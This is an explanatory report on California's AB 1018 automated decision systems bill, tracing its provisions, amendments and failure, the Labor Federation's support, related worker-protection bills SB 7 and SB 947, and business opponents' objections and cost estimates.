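# The California Labor Federation's support for AB 1018, the bill on automated decision systems

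## What would AB 1018 have required?

AB 1018, the Automated Decisions Safety Act, was a California bill about software that scores, sorts or recommends people to inform decisions such as whom to hire, whom to rent to and whose loan to approve. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on February 20, 2025. The California Labor Federation was among the organizations that registered support. Legislative documents list it under its formal name, the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO. The federation consists of more than 1,300 unions representing 2.3 million members, in industries from construction and retail to health care and entertainment, according to its *About Us* page. The bill covered many kinds of decisions besides employment, including housing, insurance and pretrial release. It failed to pass the Senate by the end-of-session deadline in 2026 and did not become law,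 according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. AB 1018 had two sponsors, SEIU California (the state council of the Service Employees International Union) and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). This committee analysis, which summarizes the bill for members about to vote on it, lists the Federation among the bill's supporters.

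The California State Assembly's *Glossary* describes the remaining steps. Policy committees hear a bill first, followed by the Appropriations Committee if the bill would cost the state money. A committee can defeat a bill by declining to send it on. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly and 21 to pass the 40-member Senate. A bill that is ready for a floor vote can also go to the inactive file. It stays there until someone gives a day's public notice to bring it back, and it dies if the two-year session ends first.

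### Two earlier bills

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt. The first was AB 331 of 2023. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023) sets out its terms. The bill would have applied to "automated decision tools" that made an important decision about a person or were a "controlling factor" in one. Developers (the companies that build the tools) and deployers (the employers, landlords, lenders and agencies that use them) would each have had to write a yearly impact assessment. Deployers could not have used a tool that contributed to discrimination, and from 2026 individuals could have sued over violations. Bauer-Kahan had no outside sponsor, and the four supporters that the committee named in April 2023 included no union. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on its suspense file, where it sets costly bills aside for a later decision,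 which killed it for the year, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*.

AB 2930, the 2024 version, got much further. The Assembly passed it by 50 votes to 14 on May 21, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2930*. The bill was broad at first, like its predecessor, but its final version covered only employment. It never came to a vote on the Senate floor. Senator Thomas Umberg asked for it to be moved to the inactive file on August 31, about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported. Colorado had by then enacted a similar law, and Bloomberg Law credited Bauer-Kahan's efforts with helping to inspire it.

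AB 1018 restored the broad list of decisions and kept much of AB 2930, but it changed the test for which systems the law covered. AB 2930 had applied to a system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning an element capable of altering the outcome. AB 1018 applied to a system that someone designed or used to "make or facilitate" the decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this test more straightforward. It also looks harder to avoid. An employer might argue that its recruiters would have rejected a candidate whatever the software produced, so the score could not have altered the outcome, but it would have more trouble denying that the score facilitated their work. However, the bill did not define "facilitate", so it was unclear how small a part a system could play and still be covered.

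AB 1018 also changed how companies had to assess discrimination. AB 2930 required them to test for "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as a system's contribution to *unlawful* discrimination. A deployer whose assessment found a reasonable risk of it could not use the system until it had mitigated the risk, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 2930*. To comply, a company had to form something close to a legal opinion about its own conduct and then disclose it. AB 1018 replaced the legal question with two factual ones: whether the developer intends the system to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability (disparate treatment), and whether the system is reasonably likely to affect such groups differently, regardless of intent (disparate impact).

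This change removed the ban, a loss for anyone who wanted a strong bill. AB 1018 itself did not stop a company from selling or using a system with a known disparate impact. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the disclosures to create a documentary record, so a company that went ahead despite a substantial and unjustified disparate impact might be sued under existing discrimination statutes. The committee also called outside audits, which AB 2930 had lacked, a "substantial but controversial" addition.

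### The text of April 10, 2025

The first committee hearing considered the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), as amended on April 10. That version would have required far more than the last version. By August 28, 2026, the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* no longer included performance evaluations by developers or any outside audits.

The requirements in the April text depended on two definitions. The first was of an automated decision system (ADS), which meant any computational process built on AI, machine learning, statistical models or data analysis that produced a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The process also had to be designed or used to assist or replace human discretion, and it had to materially affect people. This wording came almost unchanged from existing state law. It covered conventional statistical scorecards as well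 as recent AI, but excluded spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave tenant screening as an example. The bill would generally cover a firm that runs a renter's background records through an algorithm and gives the landlord a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, but it would not cover a firm that only compiles the records.

AB 1018 defined a consequential decision as one that materially affected the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of any of sixteen things, including employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, financial services, criminal justice, elections and government benefits. Employment-related decisions covered pay, hours, schedules, performance evaluation, hiring, discipline, promotion, firing, the assignment of work, productivity requirements and workplace safety, so the bill applied to current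 workers as well as job applicants. The committee cited a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers wrongly lost their eligibility for a bonus. The bill would have covered such a system because a bonus is compensation.

The bill exempted systems whose sole purpose was cybersecurity or the operation of aircraft, and using a consumer credit score would not by itself have created any duty.

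AB 1018 would have required developers to conduct a performance evaluation of each covered system. The first evaluation would have been due before January 1, 2027 for systems in use or on offer before January 1, 2026, and before release for newer systems. Developers would then have had to repeat the evaluation at least once a year and whenever they changed a system in a way that materially altered its uses or outputs.

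The developer would have had to list every purpose for which it intended the system (the "developer-approved uses") and, for each, document the accuracy and reliability it expected and answer the two questions about disparate treatment and disparate impact. If either answer was yes, it would have had to describe the conditions under which the difference would occur, whether the difference was necessary for that use, and whether it had considered alternatives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites a Reuters report that shows why such a test might be worth having. Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 had realized that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

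The bill would then have required an independent auditor to check that the developer had carried out the evaluation properly, and the developer to publish a high-level summary of the auditor's feedback. The developer would also have had to give each deployer the results of the latest evaluation and instructions for use, but could have redacted trade secrets if it gave notice and a reason. The bill would have prohibited advertising to consumers a level of performance that the latest evaluation did not substantiate.

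From January 1, 2027, deployers would have had to give a person a written notice in plain language before finalizing a decision. The notice would have had to identify the system and its developer, the personal characteristics it would assess, where the information came from, and whether a human would review the output or the outcome. Deployers would also have had to give the person a reasonable opportunity to opt out of the system. They could have refused only in a medical emergency or, for certain financial firms, when the decision concerned financial services. This opt-out was broader than the one in the two earlier bills, which applied only to decisions based solely on a tool's output, and only if an alternative was technically feasible. The bill did not specify what procedure had to replace the system.

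Within five days after the decision, the deployer would have had to send a second notice. It would have listed the characteristics and sources the system had used, any key parameters that had disproportionately affected the outcome, the role of the ADS, and whether human judgment had been involved. The person would then have had 30 business days, or about six weeks, to correct wrong personal information and appeal the outcome. The deployer would have chosen who heard the appeal, and would have had another 30 business days to act on a properly documented request. If it concluded that the decision was wrong, it would have had 30 more days to rectify it.

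Deployers whose use of a system directly affected more than 5,999 people in a three-year period would also have had to hire an independent auditor before January 1, 2030, and every three years after that. The auditor would have compared the system's observed accuracy and reliability with the developer's predictions, documented any disparate impacts, and noted whether the developer had anticipated them. The April text called this audit an impact assessment. A summary would have had to appear on the auditor's public website.

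AB 1018 would have let the Attorney General, local public prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department sue developers, deployers and auditors. The Labor Commissioner could also have sued over employment decisions. A court could have ordered a violator to change its conduct and imposed a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike the earlier AB 331, the bill gave individuals no right to sue under its provisions. It also specified that it would not diminish an employee's rights under a collective bargaining agreement.

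### An example: 2,000 job applicants a year

Suppose an employer buys software that reads résumés and gives each applicant a score from 1 to 100. The employer uses it to score 2,000 different people a year, beginning in January 2027, and its recruiters interview the highest scorers. The software issues a simplified output and assists a hiring decision, so it is a covered ADS even though the recruiters make the final choice. The software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

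If the company has sold the product since 2024, it must complete its first performance evaluation before January 1, 2027, and a new one every year after that. If the evaluation shows that the software tends to give lower scores to women than to men, the company must report the conditions under which this happens, say whether the difference is necessary for ranking applicants, and disclose whether it considered alternatives. It can still sell the product, but the employer now has a document describing the problem and would find it difficult to claim later that it didn't know.

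The employer owes each of the 2,000 applicants, including those it hires, one notice before the decision and another after it. It also has to offer all of them the opt-out, so it needs a way to assess applicants without the score. The possible penalty for ignoring these requirements is hard to calculate because the text did not make clear what counted as one violation. The maximum would be $25,000 if a court treated the failure to send the first notice as a single violation, but $50 million for one year if it counted each applicant separately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that this might need clarifying.

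A rejected applicant might have eight years of relevant experience that the software recorded as three. From the second notice, she learns what the system assessed and where the information came from. She sends proof of her employment history, asks for a correction and appeals. If everyone uses the full time allowed, nearly four months could pass before the employer has to correct the decision, and by then someone else probably has the job. The committee acknowledged that rectifying a decision may not be feasible in that situation. The employer could also deny the appeal if it explained why.

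If the employer never sent the notices, she could take the matter to the Labor Commissioner or the Civil Rights Department, but she could not sue under AB 1018 herself. She could still sue under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's law against job discrimination, if she believed the software had marked her down because she is a woman. The employer's compliance with AB 1018 would be relevant evidence in that suit but would not settle it.

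Whether the employer needs an audit depends on the total number of people it has scored. It has scored 2,000 by the end of 2027 and 4,000 by the end of 2028, and it passes the limit of 5,999 late in 2029. Since the audit would be due before January 1, 2030, the employer would in practice have to engage an auditor before passing the limit. If the audit was unfinished at the deadline, the employer would have to stop using the software for these decisions until the audit was complete. The size of its workforce would make no difference, whereas AB 331 had exempted most deployers with fewer than 25 employees from several duties. An employer that scored 1,999 people a year would reach only 5,997 and need no audit, but it would still have to give every applicant the notices, the opt-out and the appeal.

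## What did the Federation do for the bill, and what did it argue?

The Federation registered its support for AB 1018 by April 2025 and still supported it that September. The record shows little else. The Federation was one of 54 supporters, including the bill's two sponsors, that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed for its April 22 hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed it again on July 15, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) did so on September 9. None of the three analyses quotes the Federation.

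All three quote a joint letter instead. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the letter, provides a copy as EPIC's *[Support] AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Forty-eight organizations signed this version, dated April 15. Six were unions or union councils, including SEIU California and the educators' union CFT, but the Federation did not sign.

The Federation's absence from the joint letter probably means little, since five other registered supporters had not signed it either. One of them, the California Professional Firefighters, wrote separately that software carries its makers' biases and that people should know when AI affects their job, health or housing. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this argument in July. The analyses do not show whether the Federation also wrote separately or signed a later version of the joint letter, whether it had backed AB 2930 in 2024,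 or whether it still supported the much weaker AB 1018 of August 2026.

The coalition made the fullest case on record for AB 1018. The Federation argued in its own name for SB 7 and SB 947, two bills that dealt only with work.

### The coalition's case for AB 1018

The coalition argued that automated decision systems already controlled access to housing, health care, jobs and credit, and that their biases were well documented. "Technology should not be a pass to violate our civil and labor rights," it wrote. It supported the bill because companies would test systems before using them on the public, and people would get notice that a system was in use, an explanation afterwards, and some control through the opt-out, correction and appeal.

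These parts depend on one another. A tenant who doesn't know that software scored her application has no reason to ask what data it used, and without an explanation she can't tell whether there is anything to correct. Testing can find problems that no individual could see, such as a system that rejects one group more often than another. The coalition added that these protections had become more urgent because the federal government was retreating from AI safeguards.

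The letter overstated the testing requirement. The coalition wrote that the people who make and use these tools would have to test them before sale or use to ensure that they did no harm and complied with existing rights. The April text required such testing only of developers, who could still have sold a system after a bad result.

The claim about control also soon became outdated, because Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to remove the opt-out after business groups called it unworkable. The Federation was still listed as a supporter of the bill on September 8.

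### The evidence

The letter cited only two examples, one from health care and one from mortgage lending. The committees supplied others, including two about work.

The health care example is the strongest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined a system that identified patients at high risk of poor health. The system gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk. It predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the need for it, and the health care system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions. An individual patient could hardly have discovered this, so the case supports a duty to test.

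It also shows how a test could miss the problem. If the scores predicted costs well for both groups, a developer that checked only those predictions would have reported that the system was accurate. AB 1018 also required developers to look for disparate impacts, but what they found would have depended on whether they compared the scores with patients' health or with the cost of their care.

The mortgage example is weaker than the coalition made it sound in its letter. The coalition wrote that banks had used lending models that were "twice as likely" to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, citing a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news outlet that covers technology. The Assembly committee cited the same investigation but wrote that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. If lenders turned down 10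 of every 100 white applicants, they would turn down 18 of 100 similar Black applicants by the committee's figure and 20 by the coalition's. The coalition may have rounded up.

The more important difference is that the committee's figure describes lenders' decisions, whereas the letter attributed the whole gap to their models. The Markup reported that mortgage-approval algorithms play a major role, but a gap in final decisions does not show how much comes from software and how much from loan officers. The bill would also have done less about mortgages than the letter implied. From the start, it let financial firms refuse the opt-out, and in July Bauer-Kahan agreed to exempt those that develop their own systems for financial services from the developer's duties, including testing.

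Amazon's abandoned hiring tool shows that a company can find a disparate impact by examining its own system. It is weaker evidence that companies need a law to make them look, because Amazon found the fault without one. However, the account came from five people who spoke to Reuters in 2018, three years after Amazon realized there was a problem, and that delay helps the coalition's argument for disclosure.

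The delivery-van cameras show a different kind of failure. The Assembly committee took the example from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. The cameras could wrongly blame any driver for what another car did, so a test for disparate impact might have found nothing. The drivers needed to know why they had lost the bonus and to have someone recheck the evidence, which the explanation and the appeal were meant to provide.

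The committee also cited a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had been highly accurate in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms. Testing before use, which the coalition trusted, could have overstated a system's accuracy in the same way if the developer did the evaluation itself. The bill's April text addressed this with outside audits of systems already in use, but Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to drop the audits of deployers.

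### SB 7 and the Federation's own arguments

The Federation's views on automated decisions are much clearer from SB 7, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that it sponsored with the Teamsters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025) includes a letter from the two sponsors and their allies, and the sponsors' answers to their opponents.

The sponsors and their allies began their letter by arguing that employers had always tried to get more work out of people, from Frederick Taylor's stopwatch to Henry Ford's assembly line, but that the new systems were more powerful, faster and worked in secret. They accused Amazon of using surveillance and algorithms to push warehouse workers to go faster, and of often firing them automatically when they broke set rules. They also named Teramind, a company whose software could flag a worker as a fraud risk because of debts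 or spending habits.

They cited a 2024 national survey in which 40 percent of workers reported some form of automated task management. The share was 63 percent among Black workers, 52 percent among Latino workers and 35 percent among white workers. These figures don't measure how often such systems cause harm.

Discrimination was part of this argument, as it was for AB 1018, but the sponsors put more weight on the pace of work, injuries and firings in which no person had exercised judgment. Their replies to business groups were specific:

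- Opponents said that the bill would produce too many notices. The sponsors answered that an employer would send one when it introduced a system, and otherwise only when it disciplined or fired someone.
- Opponents wanted to keep software that predicts unlawful behavior. The sponsors called such prediction pseudo-scientific and said that it could rest on where a worker lived or how poor they were.
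- Opponents considered an appeal unnecessary if a human was already involved. The sponsors replied that it guarded against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

The sponsors lost the last two of these arguments before the bill passed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) records that Assembly amendments removed the appeal, the right to correct data, the ban on predicting behavior and workers' right to sue. The bill still required employers to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before first using it, and to tell job applicants if they would use one in hiring for the position. Employers could not rely solely on a system to discipline, fire or "deactivate" workers (cut off their access to a platform such as a ride-hailing app). If they relied on it primarily, a human had to review the output along with any other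 relevant information. They also could not use customer ratings as a system's only or main input for employment decisions.

The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 to 17 on September 11, 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13. He accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers in some cases, but objected that the notices would apply to "even the most innocuous tools" and that the limit on customer ratings would remove a way to reward good employees.

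### SB 947 and the 2026 package

The unions responded with political pressure. In February 2026 the Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, a former Assemblymember, joined other labor advocates in urging Newsom to regulate AI (Johnson, 2026, *‘Be on the right side of history’*). Newsom was expected to run for president, and union leaders said his decisions on their bills would affect whether they supported him.

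McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, was narrower. The Senate passed it 29 to 9. The version of June 16, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), did not require notice before use or notice to job applicants, and it did not limit customer ratings. It was stricter than SB 7 in one respect. An employer that relied primarily on a system's output to discipline or fire someone had to have a human reviewer investigate independently, and could not use the output if the employer failed to corroborate it or the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

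A coalition that included the Federation cited a 2025 survey by the website ResumeBuilder to show the need for this. The survey found that 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those, or about 12 percent of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. SB 947 would directly affect this minority most, though the duty to corroborate would also apply to managers who had a nominal role and mostly followed the software's recommendations.

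Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026. An early version of Johnson's report on the signing, which Lost Coast Outpost reprinted as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), noted that the bill had also lost an appeals process and workers' right to sue during the session, and that it no longer covered contractors. Excluding contractors matters for deactivation because many people who work through apps are contractors.

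Gonzalez conceded that "it should be a stronger bill", but argued for it on the grounds that nobody should suffer "the indignity of being fired or disciplined by a robot" without human oversight. The coalition's case for AB 1018 was mostly about wrong or biased decisions, while her argument would also apply when the software is right. AB 1018 would have let an employer leave the decision to a system as long as it met the bill's other requirements. SB 947 forbids that for discipline and firing, however accurate the system is.

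SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions asked Newsom to sign. He signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. AB 1018 never reached him, so it was not among the nine. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed four of the new laws as its own, three of them co-sponsored with the Teamsters. The four were SB 947; SB 951, on information about layoffs caused by AI; AB 1331, which bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms; and AB 1883, which bans surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data.

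In the same release, Gonzalez said the four laws began to establish human control over AI at work, limited surveillance and put workers first. She told Johnson there was more to do, especially on AI in health care. All these statements were about the bills Newsom had signed or the wider campaign, and none mentioned AB 1018.

### What each bill offered a worker

The three bills shared a definition of an automated decision system, but they overlapped less than that might suggest. This table compares the strongest version of AB 1018 with SB 7 as it passed and SB 947 as it stood in June 2026.

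| | AB 1018 (April 2025) | SB 7 (as passed) | SB 947 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Work, housing, credit, health care and others | Work only | Work only |
| Testing for disparate impact | Yes, by the developer | No | No |
| Notice before use | Before each decision | To workers and job applicants | No |
| Notice after a decision | Yes | Discipline, firing and deactivation | Discipline, firing and deactivation |
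| Opt-out | Yes | No | No |
| Correction and appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Human review | Not required | Required if the employer relies mainly on the system to discipline, fire or deactivate | Same, and the employer may not use output it cannot corroborate |
| Civil penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | $500 | $500 per violation |

A rejected job applicant would have gained most from AB 1018. Under SB 7, she would have learned only that the employer used an automated decision system. SB 947 appears to give her nothing. Its June text counted hiring as an employment-related decision and barred employers from using predictions of a worker's behavior in such decisions, but it defined a worker as an employee or contractor, which leaves out most applicants. Neither the Federation nor the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mentions hiring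 when describing the final law.

SB 947 is better for an employee whom software has marked for dismissal, because it requires a human to investigate before the employer decides. AB 1018 offered an explanation and an appeal only after the decision. As for the van driver who lost a bonus, AB 1018 clearly covered pay, but SB 947's review would help only if the loss counted as discipline.

A worker could have used the protections of both laws, but a clause in the Federation's bills might have weakened AB 1018. SB 7 would have exempted employers that complied with its notice rules from "substantially similar notice and appeal provisions" on employment decisions in any other state law. The June text of SB 947 had a similar clause, with an exception for businesses subject to California's main consumer privacy law. If SB 7 and AB 1018 had both become law, an employer could have sent the SB 7 notices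 and claimed to be exempt from AB 1018's notice and appeal requirements. A court would then have had to decide whether SB 7, which had no appeal process, could override the one in AB 1018.

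## What did opponents object to, and what did they win?

In July 2025 opponents got rid of the opt-out and outside audits for deployers, and in September they won an exclusion for generative AI, which produces text or images. They failed to remove the notices, the right to correct data or the right to appeal, and they still opposed the bill that September.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the main coalition, which included trade groups for technology, insurance and staffing companies. Credit unions and other financial groups wrote their own letter, and so did a health coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and drug researchers. The number of opponents grew even as amendments cut back the bill. Legislative analyses list 41 in April, 19 of which would have accepted an amended bill, then 66 in July and more than 80 in September. The University of California had joined by July,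 and Los Angeles County and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state courts, had joined by September. These bodies would have had to comply with AB 1018 themselves, because it applied to public agencies as well as companies.

### Breadth and small firms

In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter of June 24, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the coalition argued that the words "assist" and "facilitate" were so vague that the bill could cover a calendar that a business checks before offering an interview, or software that routes callers within a medical center. The coalition wanted the bill to cover only systems that fully replace human decisions.

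Some of the Chamber's examples are strained, such as climate-modeling software, which doesn't evaluate anybody. But the State Water Board had a similar concern and reported that the definition could cover Excel workbooks. The Chamber's proposed change would have exempted résumé-scoring software whenever a recruiter made the final choice, so an employer could have avoided the law by having someone approve the results.

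The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded in April that the bill's terms arguably included tools that posed little threat of discrimination or played a minor role, and recommended more discussion. The amendments of September 5 excluded generative AI and added several exemptions, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Late amendments also clarified that the bill covered tools that evaluate people and make predictions or recommendations about them, which should have excluded calendar tools. The exclusion for generative AI is harder to defend, because a chatbot can also rank résumés, and an employer that used one for this might have escaped the bill.

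The Chamber also wanted to exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees. The committee answered that a small start-up could build a system that many people used, so the bill instead limited deployer audits by the number of people affected. This answer is good for developers but weaker for small deployers, because a landlord with two employees who used software to screen ten tenants a year would still have owed each tenant the notices and an appeal. The July amendments did not add the exemption, and the Chamber was still asking for it in August.

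### Notice, opt-out and appeal

The Chamber wanted all of these deleted. Its best example was staffing agencies, which search their own databases, job boards and the wider internet, sometimes for people who aren't looking for work. An agency doesn't know whom to notify until it has used the software, so to give notice first, it would have to contact every potential candidate.

The Chamber had several arguments against the opt-out in particular:

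- A factory might use cameras that stop a machine when a worker has no helmet. It could not let workers opt out without risking injuries.
- A business would need a second process for everyone who refused the first, which small firms might be unable to afford.
- Some medical software has no practical substitute, such as the algorithms built into MRI machines.
- If some groups opted out more than others, systems that keep learning from new data could become more biased.

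The first three are real difficulties, but they support adding exceptions more than deleting the right for everyone. The Assembly committee roughly agreed. It accepted that the bill might need more exceptions but did not see why notice and opt-out were unworkable in every case. It had more doubts about the appeal, which might come too late to undo a hiring decision.

Bauer-Kahan then dropped the opt-out, which the committee had partly defended, but kept the appeal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she agreed to the removal in July and also agreed to require only a general notice before a decision, "not one personalized for each subject".

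The second promise was only partly kept. In another letter on August 13, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the amended text merely allowed deployers to send the notice by automatic reply. Deployers still had to tell each person which characteristics the system would assess and where the information came from. This may not matter much for ordinary job applicants, because an employer could put the same list in the message confirming receipt of an application. An automatic reply would not help with the factory camera, or with candidates who had never applied.

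The bill still required an individual notice after the decision. The Chamber objected that employers had never had to send personalized explanations to most rejected applicants. That would be a new burden, but a company that can score thousands of applicants automatically can probably automate much of the explanation too.

### Outside audits

The Chamber argued that very few companies, perhaps only one, could do the audits the bill required, and that these auditors could charge what they liked and would see developers' trade secrets. It preferred to let companies assess themselves.

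The Assembly committee replied that AI governance frameworks generally called for independent evaluation rather than trusting companies to regulate themselves. It agreed that audits could be expensive and that their timing needed more discussion.

Bauer-Kahan made large concessions in July. She removed the audits of deployers and postponed those of developers until 2030, to give the market for auditors time to develop. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the deployer audits were being removed "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight". Bauer-Kahan also limited developers' own evaluations to one a year. The earlier text had required another after any substantial modification, which the Chamber said would discourage companies from updating their software.

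The Chamber objected in August that the delay only "kicks them down the road". It also pointed out that some deployers could still need audits because they would take on a developer's duties. This could happen if a deployer used a system on more than 6,000 people in three years for a purpose the developer had not approved.

The Chamber was wrong by then in another complaint, that auditors would bear no liability and developers would have to answer for auditors' mistakes. The July 17 text let public prosecutors sue auditors. It held developers liable for duties they hired others to perform, but excluded auditing.

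### Enforcers and penalties

The Chamber was glad that individuals could not sue, but it wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer. It argued that otherwise a business might be in compliance in one county and in violation in the next.

Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to reduce the number of local prosecutors who could sue, but it is unclear by how much. In August, the Chamber counted only three remaining enforcers: the Attorney General, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the same text, also lists district attorneys, the city attorneys of the largest cities and some other local prosecutors.

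The dispute over penalties was more serious because the bill left the meaning of "violation" open. The maximum penalty for failing to notify 100 applicants could be $25,000 or $2.5 million, depending on how a court counted violations. The Chamber compared this with California's main privacy law, under which 100 violations would cost at most $250,000, or $750,000 if intentional. It also noted that AB 2930 had reserved the $25,000 penalty for violations involving algorithmic discrimination, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill confirms. Under AB 1018, an employer could owe that penalty for failing to give a notice, even if nobody was harmed.

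If a company didn't give the Attorney General an evaluation within 30 days of a request, the bill explicitly made each further day of using the system another violation. Ten more days of use could therefore add $250,000 in penalties.

The September amendments gave courts a list of factors to consider when setting a penalty. A judge could have used those factors to choose a sum far below the maximum, but not to decide how many violations there were. The Chamber had also asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty.

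AB 1018 required developers to disclose when their tools produced different results for different groups, but it did not prohibit those differences. The Chamber overstated the bill's effect when it claimed that the bill effectively created strict liability for disparate impact. It gave the hypothetical example of a health care provider fined because its tool produced different results for different groups.

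### Overlap with existing law

Financial groups, including the California Credit Union League, objected that federal law already covered much of what the bill would require. Lenders must tell people why they were denied credit and give them a way to dispute inaccurate information. The groups argued that the bill's right to correct data would duplicate these rules, and that an appeal would require manual underwriting, which mortgage lenders had not regularly used for nearly three decades.

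The groups' specific examples of duplication were correction and appeal, but lenders still had to provide both after the amendment the groups won. The amendment instead exempted financial firms from the developer's duties for their own systems, so consumers lost the testing, which the groups had not shown to be redundant.

The Chamber argued more broadly that California needed no new standards for software because discrimination was already illegal whether a person or a computer did it. It had offered to sponsor a bill to make that explicit. It also objected to AB 1018's definition of disparate impact, which included any differential effect on a protected group. Employment law requires a disproportionate *adverse* effect, so a developer might have to report a disparate impact that no court would recognize as one.

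An amendment before the June letter specified that the definitions were only for compliance and documentation and did not change civil rights law. The Chamber still considered the definitions misleading. The Assembly committee answered that the bill supplemented discrimination law by creating records that people could use in lawsuits. In LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, agreed with the bill's supporters that people can't contest an automated decision without knowing that a system was involved.

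Finally, the Chamber argued that people are biased too, perhaps more than software, and that an automated decision is easier to trace and correct. It said that if the bill made software too risky, businesses would go back to human judgment and discrimination might get worse. The comparison is fair, and it counts against the opt-out, which would have sent people back to human decision-makers. But it is a poor argument against testing, because the advantage the Chamber claimed for software depends on someone examining the results.

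The Chamber also asked for a clause to stop cities and counties from making their own rules, and for protection against overlapping rules from state agencies. The Assembly committee saw value in a uniform standard if it was strong enough, and left the question to Bauer-Kahan.

### What was left for workers

By September 2025 the bill had changed as follows:

| | April 2025 | After September 5, 2025 |
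|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Covered if it met the general definition | Excluded |
| Testing by developers | At least yearly | Yearly, with an exemption for financial firms |
| Outside audits of developers | From the first evaluation | From 2030 |
| Outside audits of deployers | Above 5,999 people in three years | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Kept, with automatic replies allowed |
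| Opt-out | Yes, with few exceptions | Removed |
| Notice after a decision | Yes | Kept |
| Correction and appeal | Yes | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | Same, with factors for courts to consider |

The bill kept most of the provisions that would have helped workers and job applicants challenge individual decisions. It also still required employers to limit the personal information they collected to what was reasonably necessary and proportionate, and to name an employee to review credible complaints about compliance.

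The bill's main loss was the audit of deployers. Without it, workers would have depended on the developer's own tests and on people noticing mistakes in their own cases.

### The cost estimates

The Senate Appropriations Committee reported in August 2025 that AB 1018 might cost local agencies, state agencies and the courts unknown amounts, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year each. UC Health, the University of California's health system, estimated $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. Enforcement would have been much cheaper. The Civil Rights Department expected to need eight new positions and about $2.2 million in the first full year, and the Department of Justice estimated $2.5 million or less.

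The largest estimates are the least reliable. The committee analyzed the July 17 text, but its estimate for state agencies still included the opt-out, which Bauer-Kahan had already removed. The estimates for state and local agencies both included audits, although she had dropped the general audit requirement for deployers.

The Judicial Council of California explained the courts' figure in its letter of August 19, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025). The council expected compliance to cost $200 million to $300 million a year. It assumed that the courts would need five years to implement the bill, hire staff to evaluate their tools, and move every trial court onto one data system. It estimated that doing the work by hand instead would cost $120 million to more than $200 million a year. These estimates cover alternative responses to the bill, so adding them would overstate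 the cost.

The council also feared losing tools it could not easily replace. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies develop the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, and the council thought these developers lacked the money and the motive to comply. State law requires courts to consider the results of a risk assessment for sex offenders, and to offer an online tool that reduces traffic fines for people who can't afford them. The council asked for an exemption, partly because state law already required regular checks of the pretrial tools' accuracy. That requirement suggests that some of the testing would not have been a new expense.

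The September amendments did not change the Judicial Council of California's position. Its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) gave the same cost figures before and after the amendments.

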